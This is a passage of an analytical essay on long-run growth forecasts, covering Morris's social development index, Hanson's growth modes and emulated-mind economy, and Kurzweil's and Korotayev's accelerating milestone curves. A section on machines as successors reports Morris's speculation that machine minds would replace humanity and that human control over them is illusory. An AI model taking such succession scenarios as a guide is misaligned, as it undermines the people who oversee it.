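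The test cannot reveal errors that are larger in some periods than in others, because multiplying a whole curve by the same number changes its height but not its growth rate. Roodman's check on his ancient data had the same limitation. Morris also judges what is absurd by what historians already believe, so the index can do little to correct those beliefs.

Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information, provides independent evidence on whether one number can describe a society. In a 2018 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Peter Turchin and many colleagues used it to code 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years on 51 variables. They combined these into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. The best single weighted combination of the nine captured about three-quarters of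 the variation among societies, and the characteristics predicted one another well across regions.

This supports Morris's claim that the aspects of large societies grow together, and the sample covers far more of the world than his two cores. It does not confirm his scores, because the nine characteristics include neither energy capture nor war-making. The sample also mostly stops before modern industry, so it provides no evidence about the century from which he projects. Missing evidence is a problem for this method as well. In 2021 members of the team retracted another Seshat paper, on belief in moralising gods, after critics objected to how it treated gaps in the record.

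### The year 2103

Morris projected the twentieth-century rates of change in East and West forward. Their scores meet in 2103, at about 5,000 points. He thought the score mattered more than the date. The index rose about 900 points between the Ice Age and 2000, so another 4,000 in a century would mean over four times as much change as in the previous 15,000 years.

The forecast depends heavily on which trend is extended. Morris calls the projection linear, but adding the same number of points every century would bring the West to only about 1,640 in 2100, and the East would never catch up, because it gained fewer points than the West in the twentieth century. To come near 5,000, the western score must multiply by 5.3 again, as it did between 1900 and 2000. A third method extends each of the four traits at its own rate.

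| What continues after 2000 | Western score in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Points gained per century | about 1,640 |
| Percentage growth of the total | about 4,800 |
| Percentage growth of each trait separately | about 33,000 |

The last figure is so large because information technology and war-making grew about 78-fold and 50-fold in the twentieth century, while energy and city size grew about 2.5-fold. Information technology and war-making also supplied two-thirds of the points that the West gained in that century. The forecast therefore rests on the traits whose scores are hardest to compare between societies. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Morris admitted that nobody knows how to compare the information on the internet with that in the largest ancient libraries.

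The date is just as uncertain. If the scores grow at steady percentage rates, Morris's published totals for East and West cross in about 2118, not 2103. Applying his own 10 per cent test moves the crossing to 2068 or 2168.

His comparison with the Ice Age also depends on measuring the rise in points. On the logarithmic scale that he recommends for seeing the shape of history, a fivefold rise in this century would be enormous, but only as large as the one people lived through in the last century.

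At least one trait has departed from Morris's projection. American energy use per person should have risen by about a quarter since 2000, but according to US government statistics it has fallen by about a fifth. Information technology has kept growing very fast, so the total score could still be rising as Morris expected, even though energy use, its supposed foundation, is not.

### Singularity or Nightfall

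Morris took a score of 5,000 points, which implies cities of 140 million people, to mean that technology would change human beings themselves rather than just enlarge the present world. He borrowed the name Singularity for this change from Kurzweil. The blog post *The Morris Theorem and Beyond* (2011) recalls that he called the alternative Nightfall, after an Isaac Asimov story. In the story, a civilisation destroys itself when darkness comes to a planet that almost never has a night.

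He believes that one or the other is far likelier than more of the same. He argues that growth has repeatedly brought societies to a limit they could not pass without changing their way of life. Foragers could not catch enough animals to feed billions, and farmers could not grow enough fodder to replace steam engines with horses. A few societies got past the limit they faced, but most did not. He thinks industrial societies are now approaching a limit too, because their fuels are finite and burning them heats the planet.

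Morris finds the same five forces behind every great collapse in the scores: mass migration, epidemics, failing states, broken trade routes accompanied by famine, and a changing climate. In the past, some region always escaped and later continued developing. Societies are now connected worldwide and have nuclear weapons, so a collapse might leave no region able to continue.

Of the possible futures, Morris in 2023 called a long stagnation "the least plausible one we can possibly dream up". He argued that if technology froze tomorrow, people would keep burning oil and coal until society collapsed. Avoiding this would require inventing clean energy and ways to remove pollution from the air and oceans, and those inventions would change everything else. He quoted a line from Giuseppe Tomasi di Lampedusa's novel *The Leopard*, to the effect that everything must change for things to stay the same.

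This argument is right that burning fossil fuels at the present rate cannot go on for ever, but its second half is much weaker, because solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear reactors can replace coal without changing what a human being is. A society could switch its energy source, grow slowly or not at all, and remain recognisable for a very long time.

The index also contains long stretches of this kind. Between 700 and 1400 the western score stayed between 28 and 34 points. After the Song dynasty the eastern score dipped, recovered and passed its old peak within five centuries. In the most famous collapse, Rome's, the score fell by a third over six hundred years, which was a disaster for many people but nothing like extinction. Nuclear weapons could make the next collapse far worse. That is a reason to fear collapse more, but it doesn't show that the middle course is impossible.

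In the interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gave the economists' case for stagnation. Each improvement in computer chips takes more researchers than the last, while the working-age population will probably peak within about 50 years. Morris replied, without giving figures, that existing computers already multiply what a smaller workforce can do. Wiblin pointed out that many people who forecast stagnation fear it will end in collapse, so their long-run view is close to Morris's. But if machines that can do science are still 50 or 150 years off, many people will live their whole lives before they arrive.

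The abilities AI systems had shown by 2026 make such a wait look much less likely. However, that evidence is independent of Morris's 2010 projection, which would be the same if nobody had built those systems.

### Machines as successors

In 2010 Morris imagined people merging with their technology, with human brains networked "like—or into—a giant computer". By 2023 he doubted this would happen. He told 80,000 Hours that a machine mind would not think of itself as artificial and would be unlikely to make merging with humans its main purpose. He compared the arrival of such minds to the appearance of a new species. Earlier kinds of human could not have understood the threat from *Homo sapiens*, let alone organised against it. He suspected that people who expect to control machine intelligence are fooling themselves.

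Morris said that, judging by the record of past species, humanity in its familiar form would probably be extinct quite soon, though he was not certain that the record was the right guide. Machines might instead ignore people, who would live as most horses do, without understanding what their owners do all day.

Morris had said in 2013 that he knew of no great shift in wealth and power without mass violence, yet he found it hard to imagine machines turning on humans. He reasoned that they would not want food or land, and he assumed that a superior intelligence would find energy elsewhere.

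He also estimated that the share of people who died violently fell from about one in ten in the Ice Age to about one in a hundred in the twentieth century. Conquerors had built larger states, whose rulers then suppressed fighting because they wanted subjects who would farm and pay taxes. He worried most about the years before machines take over, when rival powers might fight a nuclear war.

Wiblin objected that rulers who live off oil fields have less need to keep their people content than rulers who live off taxes, and that rulers whose machines did all the productive work would have even less. Morris thought there would be little left to fight over. But his explanation for the decline in violence assumes that rulers gain from peaceful, working subjects, and full automation would remove that gain. The past decline is therefore weak evidence for peace after a singularity.

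### Do values follow energy?

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris argued that how a society captures energy largely determines what its people think is right. Foragers own little and move often, so they tend to resent anyone who tries to get rich or give orders, but they tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farming needs a lot of heavy labour, which Morris thinks only hierarchy could organise on a large scale. Farmers therefore came to accept kings, rich landowners and the authority of husbands, and to approve of violence mainly when their superiors used it.

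Fossil fuels changed the incentives again. Industrial economies needed educated workers who could move between jobs and customers who could afford the products, while machines and smaller families freed women from much of the work that had kept them at home. People came to reject political and sexual inequality, tolerate some inequality of wealth, and condemn violence more strongly than ever. Morris sums this up as "each age gets the thought it needs".

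If Morris is right, today's values are unlikely to survive a singularity unchanged. He argues that support for equality grew partly because employers needed skilled workers and paying customers. If machines did all the work, that need would disappear, and a society might again come to see rule by a small group as natural. After a Nightfall, energy use would fall, and something like the farmers' morality could return. The theory cannot predict the machines' own values, because it is based only on societies of people who ate, aged and had children.

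The book grew out of Morris's lectures at Princeton and includes four replies to them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from the values they ought to hold. Evidence that most farmers accepted slavery does not show that slavery was right for them. She also doubted that anyone could believe the theory about their own values. People who oppose slavery think it is wrong, and their opposition would weaken considerably if they decided it was merely useful to a coal-burning economy.

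Richard Seaford, a classicist, objected that Morris had mistaken the outlook of the powerful for that of an entire age. Classical Athens, for example, was a farming society whose male citizens prized political equality. Seaford also thought that the present age badly needs to restrain its consumption but is not doing so. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, thought Morris gave no sense of what it was like to live by the values he described.

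Korsgaard's objection limits the use of the historical pattern without refuting it, because a forecast that people will accept some future order is not a reason to accept it. Seaford's objection weakens the forecast more. If Athens and the Persian Empire had similar sources of energy but disagreed sharply about who should rule, then energy does not determine the answer, and the values of a society after a singularity would depend a good deal on who won its internal arguments.

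The novelist Margaret Atwood gave the remaining reply, and her complaint was simpler. As Morris retold it to 80,000 Hours, she said that stories are about human beings, and that in the world he described the human interest would die, along with everything that makes life worth living. Morris thought she might be right. He doubted that machines would make sense of events through stories at all, and expected them to write books for people only as long as people could make them do it.

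## Robin Hanson's growth modes and his society of copied minds

Morris said little about how the machines that succeed humanity would live. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, has described their wages, marriages, office politics and cooling pipes. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until the end of 2000) estimated how fast the economy would grow after its next great transition. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumed one technology that could produce such growth and worked out what kind of society would use it.

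### Three modes in two million years

Roodman, in his essay for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to model output, rather than population, over so long a span. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad De Long, who could estimate output from population because income per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson had only two population figures, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE.

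Hanson fitted a sequence of growth modes to history, periods that each have their own steady doubling time, whereas von Foerster and later Roodman fitted one accelerating curve. He counted three modes and compared them with the growth of animal brains before humans, when the largest brain on Earth doubled in size about every 34 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before | Growth in output it added |
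|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE | 152-fold (over brains) | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246-fold | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold | over 580-fold by 2000 |

The model also needs a rule for moving from one mode to the next. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, Hanson combines them as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

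where a measures how sharply the new mode replaces the old. When a is 1, the two simply add. When a is large, the formula gives roughly whichever is bigger, so growth jumps to the new rate almost at once. When a is close to 0, the changeover is very slow. Hanson's estimates were 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

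On these figures, the growth rate took about 2,400 years, or one-hundredth of a hunting doubling time, to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the hunting and farming rates. The same part of the move from farming to industry takes about 430 years, nearly half a farming doubling time.

The slow changeover also explains why the table gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson estimated that it was doubling about every 15 years and was only partway to the full industrial rate. The model overestimated later growth. It implied that growth would approach 6 per cent a year by 2020 and that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. Some of the gap comes from De Long's series, which credits new goods with more growth than standard statistics do. Even so, the economy shows no sign of moving towards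 a six-year doubling time.

### From ratios to a doubling time of days

Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. Dividing this by the speed-ups in the table gives possible doubling times of 15, 9 and 16 days. An economy that doubled every 16 days for a year would grow about seven-million-fold. Hanson thought such growth would reach basic physical limits within a few decades at most.

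He estimated the date similarly, by assuming that industry would last about as many doublings as an earlier mode. Comparisons with hunting and farming gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote. The comparison with brains gave 2072. When he counted only the doublings of the industrial part of the economy, the dates became 2067, 2075 and 2120.

In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Hal Finney (2004) reposted on a futurists' mailing list, Hanson described what people would see if the transition were as gradual as the last one. In his example, the world economy grows by 6 per cent in 2040, and the rise in the growth rate in 2041 looks like ordinary noise. Growth then reaches 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044 and 500 per cent in 2046. Anyone who waited for proof before finding an income other than wages might run out of time.

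### What two transitions can show

The three speed-ups look very similar, but one compares human output with animal brain size, and Hanson acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. That leaves two transitions between economies. Even if the next speed-up came from the same distribution as those two, it would have a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range between them, and the method cannot show how far outside.

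The similarity of the speed-ups also depends on the model. Hanson's first version added exponential curves together and needed four of them, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that he found hard to interpret. It fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. But its speed-ups ranged from about 4-fold to 270-fold, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message announcing the first draft.

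He also tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. Output in his series grew 37-fold over the following century. The four-curve version predicted 35-fold growth. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold, mainly because it placed the industrial changeover forty years too late. It still gave almost the same final doubling time, 6.4 years, so Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates. The test could not show whether the model would have predicted the industrial revolution, which was already in the data by 1900.

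Other researchers doubted the pattern itself. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, judged that a single modern transition fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. Roodman, commenting on the same essay, complained that Hanson never systematically measured how well his model fit the data. Cold Takes calls the projection a reasonable best guess but sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes a test. If foraging was one mode, archaeologists should find that foragers' capacities grew fairly smoothly.

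Hanson's wording became more cautious as he revised. In the draft of May 2000, he concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the final version (Hanson 2000), he wrote "could see", and he said in the abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days. This caution fits the evidence. The growth rate has risen enormously twice before, which makes another rise worth considering, but two cases are too few to predict its size.

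### One new technology and unchanged people

Such fast growth would also need a cause. Finney noticed that Hanson had argued elsewhere that no single technology was likely to cause it. In his 2004 essay, Hanson made an exception for labour. People spend only a small part of their income on land and energy, so cheaper energy or new land in space would change little. About 70 per cent of world income pays for human work, and the number of workers grows slowly. If factories could make workers, that limit on growth would disappear.

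Hanson doubted that programmers would write software able to do human work any time soon. He asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered that it had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human abilities. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

Hanson thought copying the software already in people's heads might be quicker. An em, short for emulation, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Programmers can run an old program on a new computer by making it imitate the old machine, without understanding how the program works, and brain emulation follows a similar idea. It requires cheap, fast parallel computers, detailed brain scans, and accurate models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. In a talk on the book, Hanson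 estimated that all three might be ready within roughly a century. The em would remember being the person whose brain was scanned, and someone would have to convince it that it was the copy.

Most of the book depends on Hanson's assumption that people could copy, pause, erase, speed up and slow down an em but, apart from a limited set of adjustments, could not redesign one. Ems would therefore have human minds, and findings about human beings would apply to them. He goes through economics, physics, sociology and other fields, applies their standard results, and moves on when a question gets hard. He leaves aside whether ems would be conscious. He describes a stable period after the transition, because people behave more predictably once they are used to a system, and he assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He told his audience he was describing what would happen "if we did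 the least to avoid it".

Unlike extending a curve, this approach lets a reader follow the reasoning and find the step that fails. Readers can also easily mistake a chain of plausible steps for a likely outcome. According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 5 per cent without that condition.

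### How cheap copies lead to low wages

Suppose a law firm needs another lawyer. Good human lawyers are scarce, so firms bid against one another and the salary can stay far above what a lawyer needs to live on. An em lawyer is a file that runs on any suitable computer. The firm profits by starting another copy as long as the copy earns more than its hardware, energy and cooling cost. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls until it barely covers those costs.

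A single em with a rare skill could refuse to work for so little unless it had enough rivals. Hanson estimates that by the time firms have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will have fallen to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Human workers would then earn too little to buy the food they need. The same reasoning applies to any machine that can replace workers, and economists have modelled it in more general terms.

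Despite their low pay, ems would work in beautiful virtual offices, which cost almost nothing to run, and they would never feel hunger or catch a disease. They would, however, work most of the time. Hanson points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, also lived near subsistence.

Cheap copies would also make growth faster. Factories can build machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra people to operate them. If factories could also make the workers, the whole economy could expand as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. Based on the time a factory now takes to make its own mass in products, Hanson estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks. This gives the forecast some support that does not depend on the history of growth modes, though his estimate also uses that history.

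### Why most ems would descend from a few hundred people

An em of an outstanding worker costs no more to run than an em of an average one. Employers therefore have little reason to copy the average worker, and copies of a few originals get most of the jobs. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he put the number of originals at a few hundred.

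To describe ems, Hanson looks at how productive people differ from others now. They are more often married, religious, conscientious and agreeable, and they work long hours, so he expects ems to be like that too. This is one of the weaker steps in his argument, because marriage is correlated with higher earnings among today's workers for many reasons, and the link may not hold among copies of the best thousand people in the world.

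Training becomes cheap per worker because a firm can spend heavily to train one em and then copy it a million times. Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. An em splits off spurs at the start of the day, each does a task that might take an hour, and then most of them end or retire. Hanson's example is a plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day, although a thousand copies each did a two-hour job every day and only one of them continued to the next morning.

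Hanson compares the end of a spur to the end of a party at which a guest took a drug that erases memories of the evening. The guest could feel close to death or could expect to wake up the next day with a gap in memory. Hanson predicts that ems will take the second view, whether or not it is true, because those who rebel will get less work and leave fewer copies.

Hanson derives the ems' morals from their poverty. Like Morris, he thinks farming taught people to accept hierarchy, and he adds that strict religion helped. But he traces values to wealth, whereas Morris traces them to energy. As industry made people rich, they drifted back towards foragers' tastes for leisure, equality and variety. Ems would be poor again, so he expects them to be more religious, more respectful of rank and less democratic, though their attitudes to sex would stay relaxed. Seaford's example of Athens is as much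 a problem for this theory as for Morris's.

### Why ems would run fast and live in hot, dense cities

People notice delays longer than about a tenth of a second. Light can travel 30,000 kilometres in that time, so two humans can meet in virtual reality from almost anywhere on Earth. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a human notices delays a thousand times shorter. Its signals have only a ten-thousandth of a second to go out and come back, so ems this fast have to crowd within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably.

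An em can also run too slowly. If the economy doubles every month, an em at human speed would see its job change beyond recognition soon after it finished training. At a thousand times human speed, a month feels like about 83 years, close to the century that Hanson expects an em to work before its mind becomes too inflexible. He considers this speed the best compromise.

Hanson expects most ems to live in a few enormous cities. Traffic helps limit the size of today's cities, but ems would visit one another by sending data, so their cities could grow much larger. The computers would give off so much heat that cooling pipes would fill about half of a city's volume, bringing in ice slurry and carrying out near-boiling water. Hanson speculated that the first such city might be in Norway, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*.

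The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so speed would divide ems into classes. The fastest ems, running at perhaps a million times human speed, would win arguments and hold high positions. An em that could not afford to retire at its working speed could retire at a hundredth of that speed for about a hundredth of the cost.

### Humans as retired investors

Humans would begin the period owning all the capital. If the economy doubled every month and their investments kept pace, each dollar would grow to about $4,000 in a year. Hanson expects humans to become very rich as a group, even as their share of total wealth falls. Individuals who owned only their ability to work could starve unless they had arranged insurance or support beforehand.

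The ems would have to let this continue. Hanson compares humans to today's pensioners. Workers do not kill pensioners for their savings, partly out of affection and partly because doing so would threaten institutions that protect workers too. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it, but a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years, longer than most legal systems have lasted. Throughout that time, the ems would have to respect the property of people who seem almost motionless to them, even as their own share of the wealth kept growing.

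The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, estimated on Econlib (2016) that only about 2 per cent of the book concerned humans. Hanson treats them as marginal to the new economy and says this makes their future harder to predict.

### Altered, enslaved or underpaid

Caplan accepted that the best workers would be copied but thought Hanson had misjudged who they would be. In another post on Econlib, he argued that employers would choose the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics who had almost no personal life and would serve without complaint. Most of Hanson's detail about ems' love lives, religion and friendships would then be close to the opposite of the truth. In the book, Hanson predicts a milder change. He expects selection and adjustment to weaken ems' inclinations towards art, sex and parenthood, but thinks the brain is too complex for anyone to remove such abilities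 entirely. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on how much obedience and initiative employers would want in the same worker.

Hanson's forecast is also sensitive to small changes in how far people can alter minds. Bayesian Investor's review, *The Age of Em* (2016), suggests that adjusting an emulated bonobo might produce a mind more capable than a human one. Hanson's method would then lose its basis, because no social science exists for such a mind.

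When an audience member asked whether ems might be property, Hanson replied that slavery is most profitable when wages are high, because an owner saves almost nothing by enslaving a worker who would otherwise earn only enough to subsist. He added that the first scans would probably destroy the brain, so the first ems would have to be volunteers, who would expect to be free, though he admitted they could be wrong. His economic argument shows that slavery would bring little extra profit, but owners would also have little reason to end it. They might value control for other reasons, such as stopping a worker from quitting or refusing to be copied.

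Ems might also resist such low wages. Hanson accepts that they could all be rich if the world strictly limited their number. Enforcing the limit would require inspecting computers everywhere, and he doubts that governments could coordinate well enough in time. His forecast of low wages therefore assumes that no such limit is enforced, and he ended his talk by telling listeners who disliked the outcome to change it. Bayesian Investor's reviewer asked how far above subsistence wages would settle, since life at 50 per cent above would be very different from life at 1 per cent above. Hanson's text suggests a figure nearer 50 per cent.

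### When other AI comes first

In the book, Hanson assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. That now looks very unlikely, because machine-learning systems produced the mathematical proofs and security discoveries that Genewein and colleagues list for 2026, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

Hanson had already answered this objection in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on Overcoming Bias. He considered it "crazy" to expect one research team to discover an insight that would let machines do nearly all mental work at once. He argued that mental tasks vary so much that machines would take them over gradually, as they have taken over physical work. Software now beats people partly because it runs on better hardware, so ems running on the same hardware might win back jobs that humans had recently lost. He thought the book would still describe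 the ems' world fairly well even if they earned only 10 per cent of world income. He raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide from at least 5 per cent to 80 per cent and offered to bet at even odds.

Hanson was right that no single team ended up far ahead of the others. But language models are one general kind of system that handles programming, mathematics and writing, which his argument from variety implied was unlikely. His bet also doesn't specify how long after ems become cheap the test would run, or what share of income they would need to earn. And ems would have to compete with AI that has been improving for however many decades brain emulation still takes.

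Hanson has since stated the argument in a form that does not depend on ems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes him as expecting the next growth mode to come from AI, perhaps as emulations and "perhaps also in more alien forms". In the recent post *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most worries about AI are worries about the future in general, which AI may only bring sooner, and that recent events have not taught people much more about AI's social effects. He also repeats that human wages will fall to what it costs to run an AI once AIs can replace nearly all labour, mentioning ems only in brackets beside AIs.

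The parts of the book based on the economics of copying carry over well to machine-learning systems. A language model is also a file that a company can run in thousands of copies, at different speeds, in large, heavily cooled buildings. The parts based on human psychology, such as the predictions about marriage, religion and attitudes to ending a copy, do not carry over without new evidence. Hanson's case for the safety of human investors also becomes weaker, because ems would remember being human and feel gratitude, while a trained system might have no such memory or feeling.

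He has not abandoned ems. Hanson (2026) presented *The Age of Em* again at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, although his posts that autumn were mostly about how cultures drift. One, from September, is titled *Don't Other AIs*.

Hanson's practical advice is the same whichever kind of machine arrives. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he proposes splitting a broad bundle of shares, bonds and property funds into two kinds of claim. One pays out if automation suddenly takes most jobs, for instance if the proportion of people in the labour force drops from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years. The other pays out if that has not happened by a set date. Workers would buy the first kind and ordinary investors the second. He estimates that someone earning $30,000 a year would pay about $300 a year to cover a 1 per cent annual risk. He writes that he knows many people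 who are very worried about AI but has yet to persuade any of them to set the scheme up.

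## Timelines of accelerating milestones: Kurzweil and Korotayev

Hanson's model relies on estimates of output over two million years, most of them educated guesses. Other forecasters use only dates. They list major turning points, usually from the origin of life or of the galaxy to the computer, and plot the gap between each event and the next. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades, and the forecasters extrapolate to the date when the gaps would reach zero.

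Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google, made these charts famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He took one of his lists from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, who thinks the list shows that change is about to slow down.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains the shrinking gaps by a feedback loop that goes back to the first cells, in which each stage of evolution provides the methods for the next. Cells took billions of years to appear, but DNA then kept a record of what worked, and later changes came faster. Eventually a species with hands and reason began to make tools, and used each generation of tools to make a better one. Success also attracts resources, which speeds up the process further. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, as shrinking transistors must, but Kurzweil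 expects another to replace it. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing.

Kurzweil estimated that the pace of technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. That figure follows if all of each decade's progress is counted at the pace reached by the decade's end. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000 years.

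Kurzweil's two best-known dates come from his forecasts for computing, not from the milestone charts. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that a judge would take it for a person. He set the singularity in 2045 because he thought computers would by then be about a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates.

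Kurzweil sees the singularity as a merger of people and machines. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian summary of the sequel, sets out the stages. Around the end of this decade, software trained on a person's messages, photographs and videos would imitate that person. Kurzweil calls this copy "You 2". In the 2030s, tiny robots would enter the brain through the capillaries and connect it to AI. In the 2040s and 2050s, people would redesign their bodies, and other tiny machines would make goods abundant by assembling them from atoms.

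Most experience would then take place in virtual reality, and most intelligence would run on machines. Kurzweil insists that this civilisation would still be human, because its machines would derive from human brains. He expects superhuman minds to act as "transcendent servants" to people who decline to merge with machines, using a trivial part of their capacity to do so. A chart of milestone dates gives no reason to expect such generosity, which depends on the merger giving the superhuman minds a human past.

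He also told a conference in San Francisco in April 2026 that nobody would die of ageing after 2032, according to a Korean newspaper report by 이 (2026), *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*. He said that a person who lives through a year now uses up a year of life expectancy but gains back four months from medical progress, and that by 2032 the gain would be a full year. In 2016 he had expected this around 2029. Even if he is right about the rate, his conclusion does not follow. Someone whose remaining life expectancy stays fixed at 20 years still has about a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, and half of such people would be dead within 14 years.

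Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) contrasts Kurzweil's view with that of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who doubts that people who merge with AI would survive. Kurzweil says that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". Schneider warns that too many changes may leave a different person, so people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. If she is right, the long-lived population Kurzweil forecasts would be made up of successors to the people who enhanced themselves.

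### The 2029 date at the end of 2026

Kurzweil predicts that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029, which looks very likely given how well language models already converse. He has also made a harder prediction, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

Researchers now argue about whether this is a few years away. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises both sides. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that progress at the AI company Anthropic had sped up, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that models could not add four-digit numbers in 2023 and have since solved, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. But the writer Ramez Naam argues that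 AI can so far automate only short pieces of AI research, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Few people in this debate would call 2029 absurd, as many readers did in 2005. The date now looks plausible for most work done at a computer, but still looks early for everything a person can do, including plumbing and nursing.

Kurzweil was less accurate about how AI would develop than about when. Honigmann, who reviewed the sequel in *The Spectator*, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million calculations a second in 2005 and 48 billion by the time of his 2024 review, a 4,000-fold gain, or a doubling about every 20 months. In 2001 Kurzweil thought the doubling time had already fallen to a year and would keep falling. In 2005 he expected that by around 2020, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate of the power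 of a human brain. On Honigmann's figure, $1,000 bought only about a two-hundredth of that in 2024. AI arrived close to his schedule anyway because companies spent billions of dollars on computers and trained their models mostly on text, whereas he had expected researchers to get there largely by scanning and modelling the brain.

Kurzweil's forecasting record is hard to score. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rated his own accuracy at 86 per cent in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower.

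The merger of people with AI is much further behind. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus notes that Kurzweil defines the singularity as people becoming much smarter by connecting their brains to AI, and that nobody is close to this. If machines match human intelligence by 2029 and the merger takes decades longer, people will spend those decades living alongside separate machine minds. That society would be closer to what Morris and Hanson describe than to Kurzweil's.

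### Korotayev's formula

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of macrohistory, noticed that Kurzweil had never fitted a curve to his own milestones. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did so for Modis's list and for another by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. He first turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 turning points a year. Then he looked for the curve that fitted best:

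y = C / (t* − t)^β

Here y is the number of turning points per year at date t, t* is the date at which y becomes infinite, and C and β are constants. R² is the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 27 | 20 |
| First | origin of the Milky Way | origin of life |
| Last | the internet and the human genome | collapse of the Communist bloc |
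| C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Singular date t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

Because β is so close to 1, the rate of turning points is roughly 2 divided by the number of years left before the singular date. That is about one per billion years when two billion years are left, one per millennium when 2,000 are left, and one per century when 200 are left. The growth is therefore hyperbolic, though Kurzweil calls it exponential.

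### Explosion or slowdown

Korotayev does not expect an explosion in the late 2020s. His main evidence is the doomsday equation for world population, which has the same form as the milestone curve and almost the same exponent and date. Population left the doomsday curve about fifty years before that date. He thinks the curve correctly indicated a turning point, at which population growth shifted from acceleration to deceleration, and that the pace of change in general is now going through a similar turning point.

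He supports the link with calculations by Alexey Fomin. World population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between each of Panov's turning points and the next, and the gaps between them shortened by about the same factor. The rate of turning points was therefore proportional to the number of people, and should stop rising when population stops growing. That would no longer follow if machines took over the search for ideas.

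Modis also expects a slowdown. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) treats each milestone as a jump in the world's complexity. He compares history to stirring cream into coffee, which is easy to describe when the cream floats on top and when the two have fully mixed, but complicated in between. He concludes that the world is now at its most complex. The comparison is loose, because coffee in a cup approaches a final, uniform state, while the Earth keeps receiving energy from the Sun.

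He fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the same 28 milestones. A logistic curve rises and then levels off, and in this case it implies ever longer gaps between milestones. The two curves matched the list about equally well except at the most recent point, but their forecasts are almost entirely different.

| Next milestones | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
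| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
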